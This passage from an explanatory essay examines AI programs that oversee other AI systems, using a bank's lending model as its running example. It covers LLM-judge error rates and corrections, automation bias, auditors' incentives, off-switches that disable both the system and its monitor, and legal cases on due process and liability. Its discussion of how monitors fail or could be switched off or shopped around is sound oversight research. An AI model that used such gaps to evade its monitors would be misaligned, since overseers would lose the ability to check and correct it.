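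GPT-5.4 had also written some of the answers. Relative to the human scores, it graded its own answers more harshly than it graded the other models' answers on average, which is some evidence against favouritism. This result may differ from Goel and colleagues' because their judges had no rubric and relied on their own knowledge.

Once the supervisor knows the error rates, it can correct the totals it publishes. Announcing that 14% of lending systems broke the law, because the program flagged 140 out of 1,000, would nearly triple the true figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that uses error rates measured on cases with human labels. In the supervisor's case:

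true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

The correction recovers the 5%, but it can't identify which 45 flags are right. It also becomes unreliable when the program is inaccurate. If the program caught 55% of unlawful systems and wrongly flagged 45% of lawful ones, the correction would divide by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would move the answer by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that several corrected estimates ranked two models in the wrong order, with confidence, when the judge was bad enough. It recommends that anyone publishing such results state both error rates, the number of labelled cases behind them, the margin of error and whether the figures are raw or corrected.

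An oversight program's error rates on one audited system may not hold for another, so Kim and colleagues advise measuring them for each pair of judge and judged model. The rates also need to be measured again when the oversight program changes, which can happen without notice if it runs on a commercial language model. If an update raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 12%, the supervisor would see 159 flags instead of 140 and might conclude that lenders were behaving worse. To detect such changes, the tester can store planted cases and re-run them after every update, as an auditor does with the bank's program.

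### Do people catch the program's mistakes?

Regulators usually respond to concerns about machine error by requiring a person to review the result, but people tend to rely too much on automated output, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

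In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people made pretrial decisions from case files, with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparities. Human review of a biased program can therefore add to the harm.

The evidence of automation bias is weaker for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants in both groups switched to wrong AI advice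 in fewer than one case in ten. They had given their own answer before seeing the advice, which may have helped.

Bank examiners are experts, so they may defer to the program less than online workers do. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using a system. An examiner who receives 140 flags, 95 of them wrong, may start dismissing flags after a few weeks, including the 45 correct ones.

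Examiners who see only flagged cases cannot find the five unlawful systems that the program passed. A random sample of 100 of the 860 passed systems would have only about a 46% chance of including any of them.

Examiners' review would be more useful if they recorded their own verdict on some files before seeing the program's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Supervisors can also plant test cases in the queue, some with wrong verdicts attached, to measure how often examiners catch the errors. Explanations help less reliably. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the program's answer is easier than solving the case alone. For example, a flag that names three log entries is easier to check than one that comes with a page of reasoning.

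The program's own confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts need review. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) tested AI agents on difficult coding tasks and measured how often a confidence score ranked a correct solution above a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. One agent's stated confidence scored 0.598, and a rating from a second model scored 0.825. Sending the less trusted half of the agents' actions to a person raised accuracy among the rest by 5 to 30 percentage points. A supervisor could sort verdicts the same way, but would first have to test the method on legal ones.

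Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a person who only approves decisions a computer has already made provides a "veneer" of oversight. To be useful, reviewers must understand the system well enough to detect its failures, and they need time and the authority to overrule it.

### Who pays and who chooses the tool

Oversight programs may give biased verdicts even if, as the Etzionis claim, they have no motives or interests of their own. The AI judges that Goel and colleagues studied favoured models similar to themselves. The people who build and pay for a program can also bias its verdicts through their choice of model, threshold and data.

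Evidence from human auditing shows how much auditors' incentives matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the audit market for some plants so that auditors had reason to report accurately. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

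A bank that chooses its own oversight program can shop for one that will pass it, without bribing anyone. Suppose five programs each miss an unlawful lender 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. An unlawful lender that tries all five has a 41% chance of finding at least one that passes it. Correlated errors would lower that chance, but sellers know that banks prefer lenient tools, and some language models already judge compliance documents more leniently than lawyers do.

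In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) describe similar pressure on the firms that companies hire to audit their AI. A firm that wants to be hired again may publish narrow, favourable findings. Companies may also avoid auditors altogether. The founder of one auditing firm said potential clients' lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if an audit found a problem they couldn't fix.

Employees who audit their own company's systems have better access, and an internal review at Amazon stopped a discriminatory résumé-screening program in 2015. But the company decides whether to disclose the results. Outside researchers who work without permission are more independent, but companies can shut them out more easily. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying they had broken its terms of service. Farley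 and Lansang conclude that governments should require AI audits, set their standards and oversee the auditors.

An international standard already covers one kind of AI auditor. ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning the policies and processes by which a company governs its AI. The final draft, which ISO circulated earlier that year, set these rules:

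- A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.
- It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment".
- Its staff must between them know AI methods, the relevant legal obligations and the client's line of business.
- It must have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

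These rules would stop a firm from designing the bank's controls and then certifying them. But a certificate for the bank's management system doesn't show that its loan program treats applicants lawfully. The standard also focuses on the people and organisations that audit, and none of the headings in ISO's published edition concerns the accuracy of the software auditors use.

A supervisor could apply the lesson from Gujarat by choosing the oversight program itself, paying for it with a levy on all lenders, and re-checking a random share of its verdicts by other means. The lender being audited would then have no influence over the choice of program. But if every supervisor bought the same program, a lender that exploited one of its blind spots would escape detection by all of them.

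### Overriding the machine

The Etzionis also ask whether people should be able to overrule an operational program. A passenger in a self-driving car might want to stop and help people trapped in a burning car, or break the speed limit to reach a hospital. But a drunk or angry passenger could misuse that ability, and individual interventions could disrupt cars that coordinate their movements for safety.

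They favour allowing overrides because free societies rarely stop people from modifying machines they own and usually punish misuse afterwards. As a compromise, they suggest that a program could assess each override and overrule some. For example, if a passenger took control and began driving dangerously, the car would pull over and stop.

That program would have the same base-rate problem as the supervisor's. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 overrides are dangerous, and the program correctly judges 90% of the dangerous overrides and 90% of the others. It would stop 9 dangerous drivers and 99 others, some of whom might be on the way to a hospital.

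The off-switch seems to contradict the idea that drivers can't override the oversight program, and the Etzionis address this in a footnote. People who use a machine must accept its monitor, but they can stop using the machine. A driver who parks the car is no longer subject to either program. The switch therefore has to turn off both programs together, because a bank that could turn off only the monitor would do so whenever the monitor became inconvenient. Engineers could build the loan program to stop making decisions when the monitor stops, and build the monitor to alert the supervisor when it is shut down.

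This arrangement works better for cars than for banks. A passenger who distrusts a self-driving car can get out, although a child crossing in front of a self-driving school bus can't switch it off. A rejected loan applicant can't switch off the bank's lending program either. The bank can, but it would lose money because its loan officers would have to handle every application by hand. To protect applicants, the supervisor would also need the power to switch the program off.

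## What the law requires before anyone is held responsible

After an oversight program flags the bank, the supervisor needs preserved evidence and a method that other people can repeat before it can fine the bank or order it to switch off the loan program. It must also tell the bank the charge and the reasons for it, and let the bank reply. An official who is free to reject the program's finding then decides the case, and the law must make some person or company responsible. Public bodies in Texas and the Netherlands ran into trouble in court after they skipped some of these steps.

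### Keeping the evidence

In 1982 a US appeals court overturned the dismissal of two air traffic controllers for drug use. The only evidence against them was a laboratory test of their urine, and the samples no longer existed when they wanted a test of their own. The controllers were able to question the laboratory's director, but the court decided that this was not enough. The case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, later became the model for a ruling about software, the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

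In an audit of the bank, the equivalent of the urine sample is the applications the auditor sent, the answers it received, and the exact versions of both programs. Suppose the supervisor measures the 15-point gap in March, the provider replaces the model in April, and the case opens in September. If nobody kept the March model, the bank can't repeat the test and can make the same complaint as the controllers.

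Results from an oversight program that runs on a commercial language model may also become impossible to reproduce, because the company that owns the model may withdraw it. The supervisor can save everything the model read and wrote, but that record doesn't let anyone run the model again. It is safer to use the model's verdict only as a lead and to prove the case with simpler evidence, such as a count of the approvals in the bank's decision log, which either side can repeat with a spreadsheet years later.

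### Program output in American courts

U.S. federal judges screen expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The testimony must rest on enough facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. If an auditor's testimony about the bank relies on an oversight program, the judge examines the program under that rule. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party offers a program's output without an expert, for example through a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer.

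The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025, with the Justice Department opposed, to publish the proposal, and public comment ran until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

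In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward and redrafted it instead. Under the new draft, a party that offers AI output must give notice and would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. The draft's explanatory note suggests questions for the judge:

- Do the training data represent the people involved in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
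- What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce its output?
- Have independent evaluators had access to it?

If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, unless an expert can show that the system rarely errs, for instance through validation studies. A supervisor whose oversight program is opaque would therefore depend heavily on tests with planted violations.

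Proposed Rule 707's prospects are poor. At a committee meeting on 15 October 2026, invited experts struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). An auditor would have the same difficulty. A program that divides approvals by applications is presumably ordinary software, and a language model that reads compliance files is presumably AI, but a statistical estimate of applicants' race from their surnames could be either. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Even if the committee revives the rule, as of May it was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

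A supervisor does not need Rule 707 if it calls its auditor as an expert witness. But a judge who admits a flag as evidence has not decided that the flag is correct. In a civil case, the supervisor must usually show that a violation is more likely than not. If only 32% of an oversight program's flags are correct, a flag alone falls well short of that standard.

Courts can confuse a confidence level with the standard of proof. In *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), a Tennessee case about teachers' bonuses, the judge reasoned that a 68% confidence level must be acceptable because a trial requires only 51%. A confidence level describes how often, over many uses, a method gives a range that contains the true value. The standard of proof concerns how likely a particular finding is to be true, which also depends on how common violations are.

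### The Houston teachers

The Houston school district began rating teachers partly by their students' progress on standardised tests in the 2011–12 school year. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores. Its program compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference could vary by chance. The district counted teachers who scored −2 or below as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. In three successive years, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of these teachers left.

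Some teachers who scored below −2 may have been ordinary teachers with bad luck. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers would score that low by chance in any year, even if SAS made no mistakes. The teachers couldn't find out whether SAS had made any, because the company treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both them and the district. The district did not check the scores, and it conceded that a teacher could not reproduce one. The union's expert also tried and failed to reproduce one, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

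The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew was wrong. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to run the whole analysis again, which could change every other teacher's score. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all of them.

Smith ruled in May 2017 that the teachers could go to trial on the claim that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Like the air traffic controllers, they were entitled to test the evidence against them. Smith did not order SAS to reveal its software. He wrote that if a public agency makes such decisions with secret algorithms that rule out a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

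The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them, but Smith held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". On this view, a public body may use a crude program if the people it affects can check the result. The district settled that October, agreeing to stop using the scores and pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

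The ruling rests on the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts governments, so a rejected applicant could not use it against a private bank. Federal lending law instead requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. But the bank's supervisor is a public body, so if it fined the bank because a vendor's secret oversight program had flagged a violation, the bank could make the same argument as the teachers. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a supervisor would be wise to buy only tools that the accused company's experts are allowed to re-run.

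This right to check conflicts with the need to hide test cases from companies that might cheat. The supervisor can resolve most of the conflict by keeping the audit set secret until it has the bank's answers, handing over the cases and the calculation when it brings charges, and writing new cases for the next audit.

### People who never learn of the flag

The Dutch government's Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) combined personal data from several public bodies to predict who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The Houston teachers knew their scores, but the SyRI legislation did not require officials to tell people that the system had flagged them.

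In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). During the hearing, the government refused to give meaningful information about how SyRI drew its conclusions. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the court was not persuaded that the authorities needed this secrecy, and that it was nearly impossible for suspects to challenge a decision to investigate them. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI. The government did not appeal, so the ruling is final, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued.

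The court found the SyRI legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", but it did not forbid governments to use software to look for fraud. Rechtenadvies (2020), a Dutch legal blog, quotes this finding in arguing that the state could use SyRI again on a better legal basis. A supervisor that scans every bank's records would therefore benefit from a statute that specifies what data it may use, which violations it may look for, and when it must tell a flagged bank.

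### Explaining a refusal without giving away the formula

European data protection law gives individuals rights against private companies that the Houston ruling doesn't provide. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached her score.

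According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It refused to say more because the rest was a trade secret. CK won in an Austrian court in 2019, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, on the ground that the company had already told her enough. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the new court listed the minimum that she needed:

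- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The judges in Vienna then asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

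The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The company might instead say how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. For example, the imaginary bank could tell a refused applicant whose debts take up 42% of her income that it would have approved her at 38%.

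An auditor can check that statement by submitting the same application with the debts changed. The applicant could also use it to correct a mistake in her data or pay off some debt. But the statement wouldn't show her whether the program treats group B worse than group A, since that depends on thousands of other people's applications.

If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets, as Austrian law did. These rules go further than the Texas ruling, which left the secret protected. They also suit oversight programs, because an authority could run its own tests on the formula without publishing it.

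### An official who can disagree with the program

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made by a computer alone that seriously affect someone. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Companies might try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve each result. In 2023 the EU Court ruled that a credit score itself counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). The rule would probably still cover the bank's program if its loan officers confirmed refusals in eight seconds.

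Smith took a similar view in Houston. The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith replied that it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard it, because the district's own policies defined ineffective teachers by that score and set a target for removing them.

An official's signature on the decision isn't enough if the supervisor also measures its officials by how many flags they turn into fines. Officials should be able to overrule the program without penalty, and should give reasons that refer to the evidence. A bank can't answer "The program flagged the bank" the way it can answer "The bank refused 55% of group B and 40% of group A, and debts explain only six percentage points of the difference."

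### Whom the policeman could cite

Etzioni and Etzioni argue that keeping the law in force in the age of AI requires new instruments much more than new laws. Their own example of a policeman and a slow Google car weakens that claim, because even with a perfect record of the car's speed, the policeman would not have known whether to cite the passenger, the owner, the programmer or the computer.

California's legislature settled the question in 2024 with Assembly Bill 1777. From July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The manufacturer, which the Etzionis' list didn't include, is the company that equipped the car to drive itself, even if another company built the body.

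Unlike an ordinary traffic ticket, the notice carries no fine under the act. The company has to pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants and can withdraw permits to run driverless cars. This is a sensible way to deal with a fleet, because a large company cares far more about its permit than about a fine of a few hundred dollars. The effect depends on what the department does with the notices. Forty notices could be alarming or very good, depending on how far the cars drove.

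In Austin, tickets for passing school buses go to the vehicle's registered owner. This worked for self-driving cars because a company ran the whole fleet. If a family owned the car, the same rule would make them pay for a mistake in the manufacturer's software.

### Buying the program from someone else

The bank bought its loan program, so a rejected applicant might want to sue the provider as well as the bank. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a California federal court, concerns whether a rejected job applicant can sue the provider of hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. Workday replied that it was not the employer.

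In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday was an employment agency. But she let part of the case proceed, accepting that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers because they had allegedly given it part of a job that people used to do, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Under that reasoning, a company whose software merely applied an employer's own criteria would not be an agent. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

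Lending has its own statute, so the decision wouldn't settle a case against the bank's provider. The distinction it draws is still useful to an auditor, who can often measure how much each company contributed to the gap. Suppose the bank raised the passing score above the provider's default, and the auditor re-runs the same applications with the default score. If the gap falls from 15 points to 6, the bank's setting accounts for 9 points, and the provider has to explain the other 6.

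A lawsuit against a provider can also have a wider effect than one against a bank. If 50 banks use the same program, a change by the provider could correct it for all 50.

### Injuries caused by software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury or property damage because of a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

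The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which is hard when the evidence is inside a model. The directive therefore lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, with protection for trade secrets. It also tells courts when to presume part of the case in the claimant's favour:

| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
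|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence it had to | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
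| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. An oversight program could help an injured pedestrian most with the second row, for example by showing that a self-driving car's braking system broke a safety regulation. The first row gives the manufacturer a reason to keep its logs, because it could lose the case without them.

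A rejected loan applicant cannot claim under the directive, because a refused loan is neither an injury nor damage to property. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The applicant can still use data protection law, as CK did, or discrimination law. EU law on race discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the bank once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, possibly including the bank's approval rates.

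### An audit that nobody has to act on

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

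The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.75 can publish that number and keep using the tool, although other laws may give the rejected candidates a claim. The law also doesn't require the kind of follow-up in Farley and Lansang's imagined audit of an insurance company. Their auditor traces unfairly high premiums in some neighbourhoods to old accident data, draws up a plan to correct them, and checks in later audits that the company has followed it.

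Many employers seem not to publish an audit. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

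The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had relied largely on complaints and received only two in two years, which isn't surprising because rejected candidates seldom know that a program assessed them.

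An agent that browses websites could do part of this work cheaply by looking for the audit reports of every large employer in the city each month and listing the missing ones. Someone at the department would still have to write to the employers, hear their explanations and impose the penalties, which start at no more than $500.

### Too much enforcement

A supervisor with good oversight programs could also go too far. Etzioni and Etzioni point out that free societies don't try to enforce every law completely. Most people break some law at some point, for example by speeding after a few drinks or failing to pay tax on a large gift to their children, so police often overlook offences. A search warrant also has to say what the police are looking for, so that they can't search through someone's life for any offence at all.

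Smart machines make fishing for evidence easy. The Etzionis describe New York's Domain Awareness System, first tested in 2012, which combines security cameras, speed cameras, licence plate readers and radiation detectors. It keeps the information for at least five years, long enough to assemble a full picture of someone's public life. The Etzionis propose laws that would require data from toll booths and cameras to be erased after a short time, except after events such as a terrorist attack, and would ban using harmless data to work out sensitive facts. Besides catching offenders, oversight programs would check that surveillance programs obey these laws.

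Companies have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals, as the US Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). Banks accept regular examinations as a condition of doing business, and their loan program has no privacy of its own to protect. Companies still have some protection. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before facing a penalty.

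The guests also had an interest in those registers, and the bank's applicants have one in its logs. A supervisor's program that searches the logs for discrimination might find that an applicant told the bank about income she hid from the tax office. If the program reports her, the supervisor has turned an audit of the bank into a search of its customers. The supervisor could prevent this by limiting the program, as a warrant would, to named violations by the bank, and by having it return totals instead of files.

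Complete enforcement would also make existing fines much harsher. If a city fines speeding drivers $200 and catches one in 100, each offence costs an average of $2. A monitor that caught every offence would raise that to $200. If each of 3,000 robotaxis briefly went over the limit five times a day, the company would owe $3 million a day, so the city would have to lower the fine or allow a small tolerance. But the company could stop nearly all of the speeding with one software update, which no city can do for its human drivers. Complete enforcement is therefore easier to justify for a fleet than for the public. Privately owned self-driving cars fall between the two, because a monitor that reports where a car was speeding also reveals where its owner went.
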